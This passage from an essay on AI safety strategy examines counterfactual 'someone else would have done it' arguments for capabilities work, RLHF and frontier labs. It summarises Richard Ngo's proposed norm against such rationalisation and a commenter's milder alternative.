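The last row is what the commenter meant by fraud. The third row could be an honest estimate, because capabilities researchers far outnumber safety researchers, which probably makes capabilities work easier to replace. Using different replacement rates is acceptable if someone has evidence for each. In this example, the net effect is positive as long as others would have done at least a third of the harm anyway.

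Different rates are much harder to defend when the good and the harm come from the same work, as with RLHF. If Paul Christiano is right that somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway, somebody else would also have supplied most of whatever safety it brought. Replacement then shrinks the benefit and the harm together, as in the second row, and can't turn a harmful project into a good one. Christiano could still claim benefits that depended on safety researchers doing the work, such as learning how to build the methods that come after RLHF.

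The argument that a lab can affect safety only by keeping up with its rivals at the frontier has a similar problem. If it is true, the downsides of keeping up are also downsides of the lab's safety work. The lab's defenders can't say those downsides would have happened anyway unless its presence made no difference to the race.

Ngo would like people to treat counterfactual arguments that are very hard to evaluate as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for example by publicly criticising their own employer. A commenter replied that rationalisation is common but saw no great alternative to people doing their best to work out what their actions would change. He worried that Ngo's norm would demand too much conformity and rule out too many good plans. A milder norm would require anyone who says "someone else would have done it" to name the likely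 replacement, estimate how much later the work would have happened, and apply the same reasoning to the good they claim to have done.
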